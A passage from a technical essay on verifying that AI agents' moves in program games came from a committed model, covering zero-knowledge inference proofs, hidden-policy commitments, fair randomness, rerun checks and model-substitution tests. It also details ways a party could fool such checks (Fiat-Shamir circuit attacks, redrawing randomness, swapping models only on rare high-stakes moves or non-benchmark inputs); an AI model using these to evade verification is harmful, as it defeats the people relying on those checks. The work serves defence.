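| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | Up to 174 tokens a minute | – | 1–3.7 s |
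| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable (2026) | Same model, 16,384 tokens | Same | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion active per token), 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt | – |

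The rows aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. For example, zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, while Sable does not. Per parameter and token, Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU.

The 2026 figures for large models come from the companies that built the systems. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and limits inputs to 16,000 tokens for now. Attestable's claimed speed is at least plausible, since Solberg's measurements work out to 44 tokens a second for a model of similar size. Solberg also works for a company, MoonMath.ai, but has published the code and measurement scripts, so outsiders can repeat the measurements. Other figures are less well documented. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites 150 seconds per token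 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a figure that noze traces to a preprint that doesn't describe the experimental setup.

*Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment from September, describes the overhead of proofs for the most advanced models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". That still looks right for a chat service that answers millions of people in real time. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, whereas protected hardware reduced a model's speed by at most 39% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. But Alice and Bob may need only one proof per game. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is a trivial amount if the game is worth thousands of dollars, provided they can wait two minutes. If Alice has the weights and a suitable machine, she can rerun the model for much less.

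FlashProve's default settings suit a one-word move, because each proof checks a single token, the model's most likely continuation of the prompt. The instructions and whatever the agent reads about its opponent would have to fit into 1,024 tokens. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. If the reply involves random choices, the proof also shows that they follow from a seed that Alice helped to set.

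Bob's choice of system also depends on whether his model is secret. Every Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Solberg recommends it only for open models. If the weights are hidden, a valid proof doesn't show Alice that they came from training. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual public statement, which contains the architecture, the input, the output and a commitment to the weights. Bob could commit to a network full of zeros and give a valid proof of its output. Alice therefore needs further proofs about what a hidden policy is.

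### Bugs in circuits and verifiers

The set of equations that represents a program is called its *circuit*. If the designers leave out an equation, the proof system can accept a proof of a wrong output. Suppose CliqueBot's circuit lacks its second equation, d × i = 1 − c. When the texts match, d is 0 and the first equation holds for any c. Bob can then set c to 0, prove that CliqueBot defected against its own copy, and receive 5. Tests would reveal the mistake only if someone tried to cheat, because honest values satisfy the remaining equation.

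Solberg's test suite corrupts every message of a proof in turn, swaps in different weights, and forges values that satisfy the equations modulo p but not as ordinary integers. Two of these forgeries would have passed if the limits on the numbers had been slightly looser.

Mistakes also occur in the Fiat-Shamir step. Some implementations of modern proof systems, including the popular PLONK, have left part of the public statement out of the hash. This has the same effect as telling Bob the vector in Freivalds' check. If the hash covers A and B but not C, Bob can compute r first and then choose a false C to fit it, as he did with (46, 48).

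The best-known failure in practice involved the cryptocurrency Zcash. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind it, found that the published parameters of its proof system included values that allowed anyone who noticed them to forge proofs and create coins from nothing. The flaw had existed since Zcash launched in 2016. The company fixed it in October 2018 and disclosed it in February 2019. It saw no evidence of counterfeiting, but zero-knowledge proofs hide the amounts in private payments, so a forged payment would have looked the same as a valid one.

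Some developers now use software to check their security arguments. According to Solberg, Anthropic proved the soundness, completeness and zero knowledge of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but only tested the C++ and CUDA programs that implement it. The definitions used in a machine-checked proof can also be wrong. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a report by Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, describes errors that an AI model made when writing definitions. The model sometimes turned "for every X there is a Y" into "there is a single Y that works for every X", and it defined dishonest provers who knew less than a real attacker would. A proof built on such definitions could pass the machine check and still not cover a real attacker. Succinct recommends that people write the definitions by hand.

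### The 2025 attack on Fiat-Shamir

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard proof system can accept false statements even when it is built correctly. They attacked the Fiat-Shamir version of a protocol based on GKR, which chains sum-checks from a circuit's output back to its input. The protocols already known to fail in this way had been designed to fail, but this one was in practical use.

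As a simplified example, suppose a circuit outputs two numbers, y₀ and y₁. The verifier checks only the combination y₀(1 − r) + y₁r, where the challenge r comes from hashing Bob's commitment. Bob claims that both outputs are 0, but he has designed the circuit to recompute his commitment and the hash, obtain the same r, and output y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1. The combination is then r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r = 0, as Bob's claim requires, although the two outputs can't both be 0. The rest of the proof is honest, so the verifier accepts it.

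The attack works for any hash function, mainly on the conditions that the circuit can compute the hash and that Bob can choose or rewrite the circuit. The researchers also describe versions in which the circuit doesn't depend on the particular hash, but these need either a very deep circuit, meaning one with a long chain of sequential steps, or further assumptions.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That is reassuring for a company that proves to its customers that it ran a fixed program correctly. But in a program game each principal submits his own program, so Bob could write one designed to make the attack work.

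The researchers also showed that for any circuit and any output Bob wants, he can build a second circuit that behaves identically on every input but for which he can "prove" that output. Testing the program's behavior therefore wouldn't protect Alice. CliqueBot would still be safe if Alice supplied the circuit herself, because it cooperates only with exact copies of its own text, so Bob couldn't rewrite it. An agent that cooperates with any program it can prove cooperative would be more vulnerable, because it could correctly conclude that Bob's program cooperates and then receive a false proof that the program defected. If the program is a neural network with a standard architecture, Bob can choose only the weights, which makes the attack much harder.

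The proposed repairs stop the circuit from computing the hash. A proof system can limit the depth of the circuits it accepts and use a hash that needs a deeper circuit, or it can refuse circuits that contain the hash. Both repairs conflict with *recursion*, in which a second proof shows that the verifier accepted the first. Solberg wants to use recursion to shrink Sable's proofs, and the second circuit has to compute BLAKE3, the hash that generates the challenges. Protection then has to come from a fixed circuit that the designers publish and Bob can't change.

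## Proving that an action came from a hidden committed policy

Bob may want to keep his policy secret even if he is willing to prove that he follows it. If Alice could read the weights, she could search for inputs that make his agent cooperate while hers defects, and a company that has paid to train a model rarely wants to give it away. But when the model is hidden, a proof of correct computation doesn't show which model Bob used, as Lycklama, Viand and colleagues point out in *Artemis* (2024). Bob therefore commits to his weights before the game and later proves that his move came from the committed weights. Cryptographers call this *commit-and-prove*.

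### The statement Bob proves

Alice and Bob both know the commitment C, the history of the game x, a random number u and Bob's action a. Bob proves that he knows weights w and an opening r such that

C = Com(w; r) and a = policy_w(x, u).

The proof reveals neither w nor r.

Suppose Bob's policy has three integer weights, 5, 1 and −3. It counts how often Alice has cooperated (x₁) and defected (x₂) in earlier rounds and computes a score:

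s = 5 + x₁ − 3x₂

It then takes a random whole number u from 0 to 9 and cooperates if u is below s. If Alice has cooperated twice and never defected, the score s is 7 and the policy cooperates with probability 0.7. If she had also defected once, the probability would be 0.4.

Bob makes a Pedersen commitment to each weight in the small group used earlier, where g = 2, h = 8 and all multiplication is modulo 23.

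| Weight | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| −3, stored as 8 | 6 | 16 |

Multiplying Pedersen commitments adds the numbers inside them, so Alice can compute a commitment to the score without knowing any of the weights. For two cooperations and no defections, the commitment is 18 × 13² = 6 modulo 23. Bob knows that it opens to a score of 7 with the random number 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

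If u is 4, the policy cooperates. Bob sends "cooperate" with a proof that the number inside the commitment is greater than 4, and Alice learns only that about the score. To justify a defection, he would have to prove that the number is 4 or less, which would require a second opening of the same commitment. He can't find one in a group of realistic size.

The proof also has to show that the score lies within a known range. Exponents in this group repeat every 11 steps, so a score of −4, which the policy would give after three defections and no cooperation, looks the same as a score of 7. In a realistic group the two would be far apart, but the proof would still have to establish the range.

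A neural network contains steps that Alice can't carry out by multiplying commitments, so Bob needs to prove the same statement with one of the general proof systems from the previous section, which also gives their overhead.

### Linking the commitment to the proof

The obvious way to show that the proof uses the committed weights is to recompute the commitment inside the proof, but this is slow. When Lycklama and colleagues did it with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, proving took 3.2 to 17.8 times as long as it did without a commitment. For some models, this check took more than 90% of the proving time with existing methods.

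LegoSNARK, a 2019 system by Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, avoids the recomputation. A proof system already commits internally to every value it uses, including the weights, so Bob only has to show that the internal commitment and the public one contain the same weights. But an efficient proof scatters the weights among many other values, so Lunar, a later system of the same kind, needs 20 proofs to realign the weights of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and another 20 to link them.

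Artemis copies the weights into the right order inside the proof, then compares them with the committed weights as polynomials. Bob's toy weights, 5, 1 and −3, become 5 + β − 3β². After Bob fixes the weights used in the proof, Alice picks a random β, or a hash supplies it. If β is 3, the committed weights give −19. If Bob had instead used the weights 0, 0 and 0, which always defect, the proof would give 0. As in the sum-check protocol, two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point of a large field, so Alice would notice the substitution. If Bob knew β in advance, he could add a correction that makes the two values match.

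Revealing −19 would give Alice one equation in three unknown weights, and after three games she could solve for all of them. Artemis therefore adds a random mask to the value. But instead of a random mask, Bob could choose one that cancels the difference between two sets of weights, so Artemis also multiplies the weights by another random number after he has fixed the mask. Leaks of this kind are easy to overlook, and Lycklama and colleagues found one in VerITAS, a published system for verifying edited images.

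For VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, the commitment made proving take 11.5 times as long with the older method and 1.1 times as long with Artemis. Artemis also completed the proof for the largest of the seven test models, a reduced GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, while the Poseidon version needed more than the 4,096 gigabytes of memory on the largest machine available.

Artemis also works without a *trusted setup*, in which somebody generates public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy the number, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Two players with no trusted third party would prefer to avoid this setup. Without it, checking is slower, taking about 6.6 seconds for GPT-2 instead of 14 milliseconds.

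Later systems can build the link into their design. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) commit to a model's weights once, in the format their proof system uses, and reuse that commitment for every request. But they don't claim zero knowledge, and their proofs may leak information about the weights, so Bob couldn't use the system as it stands for a policy he wants to hide.

### Who draws the random numbers

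If Bob draws u himself, he can redraw until he likes the result, and the proof will still be valid. At a score of 7, each draw has a 30% chance of producing a defection. Ten private draws include at least one defection with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, and he needs 3.3 draws on average to find one. He could then defect in nearly every game while proving each time that he followed a policy that cooperates with probability 0.7.

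Hashing Bob's own messages to get u doesn't solve this, because he can change a message slightly and hash it again. Lim and Yong measured how fast such a search can be. Their system divides a model's computation into chunks, commits to the values at each chunk boundary, and proves only a random sample of the chunks. In their test with Llama 2 70B, the sample was 3 of 161 chunks, plus the first and last chunks, which the system always proves. A single false chunk therefore had a 1.9% chance of being sampled. If a hash of the prover's own commitments determines the sample, a cheating prover can lower that chance further by retrying until the sample misses the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

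Alice therefore has to contribute to the draw. In *joint coin tossing*, an idea that goes back to Manuel Blum's 1981 paper on flipping coins by telephone, the two players proceed as follows:

1. Bob draws a number b from 0 to 9 and sends Alice a commitment to it.
2. Alice draws a number from 0 to 9 and sends it openly.
3. They use the last digit of the sum as u, and Bob proves that his move follows from this u.

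A player who draws a number uniformly at random prevents the other from biasing the result, as in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues. The commitment fixes Bob's number and hides it while Alice chooses hers.

Bob still learns u before Alice does, so he may claim his connection failed and ask to start again. If she agrees, he can redraw as before. Lim and Yong accept that a prover may refuse to answer after an unfavorable challenge, but they require that retries and new session numbers give no new chance of a favorable one. They also warn against letting the prover register many commitments and pick one later, or choose which past value of a public random source to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rules could treat a broken-off game as mutual defection. Bob would then get 1 for breaking off, compared with 3 if he and Alice both cooperated.

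If u is public, Alice can gradually work out the policy. Once she has seen it cooperate at u = 6 and defect at u = 7 with the same history, she knows that the score is 7. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how to keep the draw fair and hidden. Bob writes a random number in binary and commits to each bit and, separately, to its opposite. Alice then sends her own random binary number, and they swap the two commitments in each position where her number has a 1. The resulting commitments are to a random number that neither could control and only Bob knows. In the paper's example, a seller who wants $17 charges $1,000 with probability 17/1000 and nothing otherwise, so the buyer never sees the actual price. This hides the probability well in a single game but less well in a long series. After 100 rounds with the same history, Alice could estimate a cooperation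 rate of 0.7 to within about 0.05 by counting how often Bob cooperates.

A *verifiable random function* needs fewer messages per round. It is a hash with a secret key that has exactly one valid output for each input, and the key holder can prove that an output is the right one. Bob publishes the matching public key before the game. In each round Alice sends a fresh number, and Bob applies the function to it to get u. Alice can't control the result because she doesn't have the key, and Bob can't choose a different u because no other output is valid. Bob must fix the key before he sees any of Alice's numbers. Otherwise he could try many keys and keep one that gives the results he wants.

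### Memory and private inputs

An agent that plays more than one round usually keeps some memory between rounds. Suppose the toy policy keeps its two counts in private memory, and Alice has cooperated twice. If Bob could enter any memory he liked, he could claim that she had defected twice. The score would then be −1, and he could prove a defection even with the correct weights and a fair u.

To prevent this, Bob commits to the memory after every round. Let Mₜ be the commitment to the memory mₜ after round t. In that round Bob proves that

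- M₍ₜ₋₁₎ contains the old memory and Mₜ the new one, and
- the committed weights turn the old memory, the public events of the round and u into both his action and the new memory.

Each commitment appears in two consecutive proofs, first as the new memory and then as the old. Lim and Yong use the same technique within a single run of a model, where neighboring chunks share one committed boundary value. The chain needs an agreed starting point, for example an empty memory that Bob opens. Alice should also accept only one successor to each commitment. Otherwise Bob could return to an earlier round after a bad result and continue from there.

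A correct chain doesn't stop Bob from showing Carol a different continuation of the same memory. This matters if his policy is supposed to remember how Alice treated other players. Publishing all the commitments in one log would expose the conflicting continuations.

A valid proof does not show that the private inputs are true. Suppose Bob's policy cooperates unless his company has less than $10,000 in the bank. If he enters $5,000 when the real balance is $50,000, the policy defects and the proof is valid, because the policy does defect on that input. Alice can ask for an input signed by the bank and a proof that the signature is valid, which can keep the balance hidden, but she then has to trust the bank.

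Incentives can sometimes replace a signature. In the auctions that Canetti and colleagues study, the seller proves that the outcome follows from the buyer's report. Nobody checks whether the report was honest, but the seller also proves that the hidden rules give the buyer no reason to lie.

### Evidence before and after the move

Suppose Bob moves first and sends his proof an hour later. If he defects against his policy, he can't produce a valid proof, so Alice will know he cheated, but he already has a payoff of 5 and she has 0. Late evidence helps her only if it can still affect something, such as a deposit, Bob's reputation or another round.

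Lim and Yong simulated a service that gives customers answers immediately and proofs later. The check rejected an answer that the researchers had tampered with. For the twelve simulated requests, making the proofs took about 31 seconds per request and checking took 0.6 seconds each. The service can record a missed deadline, but Lim and Yong leave the penalty to whoever runs it.

To prevent the deviation, the game has to reject any move that comes without a valid proof. It can do this if moves pass through an intermediary, such as an exchange or a blockchain program that holds both players' stakes and checks the proof before counting the move. It can't reject something Bob does in the world, such as failing to ship the goods Alice has paid for. Even with an intermediary, Bob can decline to move, so the game needs a rule for how to count a missing move.

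In a game where both players move at once, Alice could read Bob's move before choosing hers if he sent it with its proof. He can instead send a commitment to the move and a proof that his policy chose it. Alice does the same, and they open their commitments only after both proofs have passed. A player who sees the other's move and then refuses to open his own must face a penalty, as in a coin toss that one player breaks off.

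### A hidden policy gives the other player nothing to condition on

With this in place, Alice knows that Bob's move will come from weights he fixed in advance. She still has no reason to cooperate, because Bob could have committed to the weights 0, 0 and 0 instead of 5, 1 and −3, and he could then give a valid proof that the zero weights led him to defect.

She can't even check whether his policy is the same as hers. In the toy group, 18 and 12 are both commitments to the weight 5, made with different random numbers. So two copies of CliqueBot that compared hiding commitments instead of program texts would always defect against each other.

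*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that commitments that depend on the other player's commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A proof about the hidden policy lets Bob reveal one property that Alice cares about and keep the rest secret.

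With the toy policy, Alice can compute a commitment to the score for any history, and Bob can easily prove before the game that the score after two cooperations is at least 7. She then knows that he will cooperate at least 70% of the time in that situation, provided the draw is fair. If that isn't enough, she can decline to play.

### Zero-knowledge mechanisms

Canetti and colleagues worked out this approach for auctions and sales. A *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns the participants' reports into an outcome. Sellers normally announce the rules so that buyers can check them, but the rules may reveal a trade secret such as the seller's costs. A trusted go-between could keep the secret, but might leak it. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price for a new poem, and the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who bid exactly that amount.

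In one protocol, the seller commits to hidden rules and proves that the rules have the promised properties. The buyer then makes a report. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules.

If the hidden price is 6 and a buyer offers 4, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 5 without revealing it. In binary, 6 is 110 and 5 is 101. A number is at least 101 if, for each 1 in 101, it has a 1 in the same place or in a place further left where 101 has a 0. The price meets this condition because it has a 1 in the first place and, although it has a 0 in the third, it has a 1 in the second, where 101 has a 0.

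The seller commits to each bit by publishing a random power of g for a 0 and a random power of h for a 1. She knows the exponent only for the base she used. She completes the proof by showing that she knows the exponent of h for the first commitment and for at least one of the second and third, without revealing which. Bob can use this method in the toy game to prove that his score is greater than 4, once he has committed to the score's bits and shown that they add up to the number inside Alice's commitment.

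Another example involves proving something about how people will behave under the rules. The seller sets a price s₁ for a 50% chance of getting the item and a further price s₂ for the other 50%. The buyer reports how much the item is worth to him. If half of that value is below s₁, he gets nothing. If half is at least s₁ but below s₂, he gets the 50% chance. If half reaches both prices, he gets the item for certain.

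Suppose s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 2. A buyer who values the item at 10 and says so gets nothing, because 5 is below 6. If he claims to value it at 12, he gets it for 8 and gains 2. A buyer never gains by lying if s₁ is no greater than s₂, so the seller only has to prove that inequality between the two hidden numbers.

Canetti and colleagues say the calculations in these examples are light enough for a smartwatch. Their general theorem covers any mechanism and any property that has a proof of reasonable length. They also sketch an extension to games with several steps, in which a player, as Bob wants to do, commits to a hidden strategy, proves selected properties of it, and then proves that each move is consistent with it.

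Their method needs a property that can be stated exactly, so they exclude cases where a regulator wants to know whether rules respect the spirit of a law. They also don't work out how a player could choose between two competing hidden contracts. Economists agree on what to prove about an auction, namely that taking part doesn't hurt the buyer and lying doesn't help him. There is no agreed list of properties to prove about a language model that plays against strangers, and proving that a network cooperates on every relevant input is much harder than comparing two prices.

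### Disclosure that depends on the other player

Bob may be willing to reveal more to some opponents than to others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to players with private information. Each player submits a device that takes the other players' devices as input and determines how its owner acts and whether its owner's information is disclosed.

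In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it doesn't attack while both seem equally likely. Country 2 could let inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also find the weak point, so it refuses. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little and the countries go to war.

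Country 2 can avoid the war with a conditional device. It admits the inspectors only if country 1 has submitted a device that will accept a fair division and won't exploit what it learns. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes country 1. Withholding is part of the punishment because country 1 would do better if it knew the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what the others cannot prevent her from getting, given what she knows. These include outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting another.

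The theorem assumes that disclosures are true and that each device can see the others. The paper acknowledges that current systems don't have these abilities. Zero-knowledge proofs could partly fill this gap. If inspectors whom both countries trust signed a sealed report, country 2 could prove that the report lists a strong army without revealing where the weak point is. It would then have less need to make disclosure conditional. But the proof would still depend on the accuracy of the inspectors' report.

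### Proving that two hidden policies are close

For similarity-based cooperation, Alice and Bob want to learn only whether their policies lie within a distance D of each other. Given commitments to their weights w_A and w_B, the statement to prove is that the squared differences between corresponding weights add up to at most D². Oesterheld and colleagues showed that even a yes-or-no signal can support cooperation.

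If one of the policies is public, Bob can prove this alone. Suppose a public model has the weights 5, 1 and −2, and Bob's hidden weights are 5, 1 and −3. Alice divides each of his commitments by g raised to the matching public weight, which gives her commitments to the differences 0, 0 and −1. Bob then proves that the squares of these differences add up to at most 1. For a large network, the calculation takes about one multiplication per weight, roughly as many as a standard network needs to process one token. The proof should therefore be practical wherever a proof of the model's output is.

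Two players with hidden policies can use the same method if both policies come from one open model. If Alice proves that her policy is within distance 3 of the open model, and Bob proves the same for his, then the two policies are at most 6 apart. Neither player needs the other's weights for the proof. The bound may be much larger than the true distance, so some pairs that are close enough would fail the test.

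Without a shared starting point, neither player knows both sets of weights, so neither can write the proof alone. They would need *secure multiparty computation*, which lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Canetti and colleagues describe how to combine it with commitments by having a participant prove that each message she sends is consistent with her commitment. They warn that multiparty computation is often far more demanding than zero-knowledge proofs and that the extra messages create new opportunities for threats. One player may also learn the result first and stop before the other learns it.

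Repeated comparisons would leak the policies. If Bob could learn the exact distance from Alice's toy policy to four suitable test policies, he could calculate all three of her weights, much as a GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to satellites. Yes-or-no answers would reveal the weights more slowly, but Alice should still limit how many comparisons she allows.

The components for such a test exist, but no working version for two hidden neural networks seems to have been published, and none of the proof systems described so far includes one. The test would also be limited by the measure itself, since two networks with nearly the same weights can still make opposite moves.

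## Checking a claimed model by running it again

If Alice has a copy of Bob's model, she can check it without a proof from him by giving it the input that Bob's agent received and seeing whether it makes the same move. Like a proof, this check works whatever hardware Bob uses. It suits CliqueBot well, because CliqueBot already has the code of any opponent it would cooperate with.

Checking a long reply is also faster than writing it. A language model writes one token at a time, but Alice can run the finished text through the model in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of such a pass at 3 to 5 times that of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation.

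### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

Alice can convince herself this way, but if she accuses Bob, anyone else has only her word against his. In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described *refereed delegation*, which lets a referee who can't run the whole program find out who is right.

Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps, and Alice and Bob start from the same state but report different moves. The referee asks each of them for a hash of the program's state after step 512. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half of the steps, and otherwise it's in the first half. After ten such questions, one step remains, and the players agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The referee recomputes only that step to see who is right. If Bob's move is false, he can't hide it by inventing hashes, because a sequence that starts from the agreed state and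 ends in a false result must contain a false step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to neural networks. It first finds the step of training or inference at which two providers diverge, then the first operator within that step at which they diverge, such as a matrix multiplication. Because it compares fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time, the providers send all the hashes at once, which is quicker than a binary search.

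The referee then compares the two descriptions of the disputed operator:

- If they differ in the model's structure, the referee looks up the structure that the client specified.
- If they differ in an input, the referee asks for a Merkle path showing that the value belongs to the agreed starting state, or looks at the earlier operator that produced it.
- If they differ only in the output, the referee recomputes the operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

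The referee reaches the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but accepts a wrong result if all of them are dishonest. Alice can avoid that risk by acting as the second provider herself.

### Why honest runs differ

The referee's method fails if two honest runs can give different results, as often happens with language models. The results differ because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

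GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests the server handles together. Bob's result can therefore change because other customers are using the same server. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small models. The outputs never matched exactly, even without random sampling.

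One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. Special GPU programs can make results independent of the other requests on the server, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Arun and colleagues built a library that gives identical results even on different GPUs. On A100 GPUs, the library added 58% to the inference time of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% for one with 8 billion. It supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models.

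Two providers running the 8-billion-parameter model this way would need about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compared their method with cryptographic proofs that required at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. Solberg's prover has since reduced this to 41 to 50 times, so the advantage of rerunning is smaller than it looked in early 2025.

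### Comparing a model's internal values

Alice can instead accept small differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. Rounding affects large values least. The verifier recomputes the recorded values in one pass and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size.

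The verifier rejects the output if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Honest runs on different GPUs and software never produced more than 28 mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these statistics, which partly explains the perfect score.

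They expect the method to struggle with light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes. It separates 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic by a narrow margin, and may do so reliably only when both sides use the same setup.

A more serious gap for a game is that the recorded values show only that the model processed a text, not that it generated the text. Bob can write "defect" himself, run the agreed model over it, and submit valid values. *INTELLECT-2* therefore combines this method with separate checks on how the provider sampled its tokens.

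### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly. A language model scores every possible next token. Common serving software adds random noise computed from a seed to each score, then picks the token with the highest total. If Alice knows the seed, she can add the same noise.

Suppose the model scores "cooperate" at 3.0 and "defect" at 1.0, and the seed gives noise of 0.2 and 0.7. The totals are 3.2 and 1.7, so the agent should cooperate. If Bob reports "defect", his token is below the highest total by a margin of 1.5. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.15, so rounding is an unlikely explanation. But in one honest setup of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a different type of GPU from the verifier's, one token in 1,000 had a margin above 4. Alice therefore has to measure the normal range for the model and hardware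 they use. She and Bob also have to draw the seed by joint coin tossing.

The method detects a changed model by averaging the margins over many tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each number is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered setup scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Attention cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
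|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Alice can learn almost nothing from a one-word move about whether Bob quantized his model, mainly because lightly altered models usually choose the same tokens, often more than 95% of the time. This matters less than it seems to in a single game, because a quantized model that makes the right move does Alice no harm. If it makes the wrong move, she can look at the margin.

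A second method compares compressed internal values, as *TOPLOC* does, and detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. Like the first method, it can't detect that Bob wrote a text himself, because he can still compute the values for that text.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried their token check on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. Two matched the precision they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A failed check shows that something differs from the reference, but finding out whether anybody cheated takes further work.

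### Tests that see only the text

Often the service doesn't reveal its seed and Alice sees only text, but she can still test whether a collection of answers looks like the claimed model's. Cai and colleagues found such tests poor at detecting quantization. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, no better than chance. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in 8 bits.

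Another statistical test compares two sets of answers token by token. When a provider used the 8-bit model for 20% of answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. Token probabilities give a stronger signal, but many services don't publish them.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does better at finding occasional swaps. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still more improbable than expected by over three standard deviations. The adjustment matters because honest services use different settings, which shift all their answers, whereas a substitute model produces a few odd ones. Across 26 services presumed honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

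The next table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but answered some of 200 ordinary requests with another model.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

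The last two rows are for the same previous release served by two different hosts, so detection depends on how a host serves the substitute model as well as on which model it is. Two older tests caught none of the 10% swaps in a comparison that used short answers.

The test is also designed to accept 8-bit versions, because services that advertise 8-bit weights count as honest. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead treats replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit as an attack. Alice and Bob would have to agree beforehand which versions count as the same model.

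All these tests assume a provider who cheats to save money and so has to swap many answers, but Bob may need to swap only one. If he plays 199 small games honestly and defects in the game with the highest stakes, he has changed 0.5% of his moves, which is a tenth of the lowest rate in the table. He can also play honestly whenever he recognizes a test. Cai and colleagues describe providers who detect benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

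### How many moves to check, and how large a penalty

Alice can save work by rerunning only a random sample of moves. If each move has a 5% chance of being in the sample and Bob deviates 20 times, she catches at least one deviation with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That probability passes 95% once he deviates 59 times.

A single deviation goes undetected 95% of the time. Against a cooperating opponent, it earns Bob 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If he loses P when caught, his expected loss is 0.05 × P, so deterring him requires a P of at least 40, eight times the highest payoff in the game.

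A penalty of 40 that he pays only once would not deter repeated cheating. Twenty deviations gain him 40, but the expected penalty is 0.64 × 40, or about 26. The rules must either charge him for every deviation that Alice finds or raise the single penalty to about 62.

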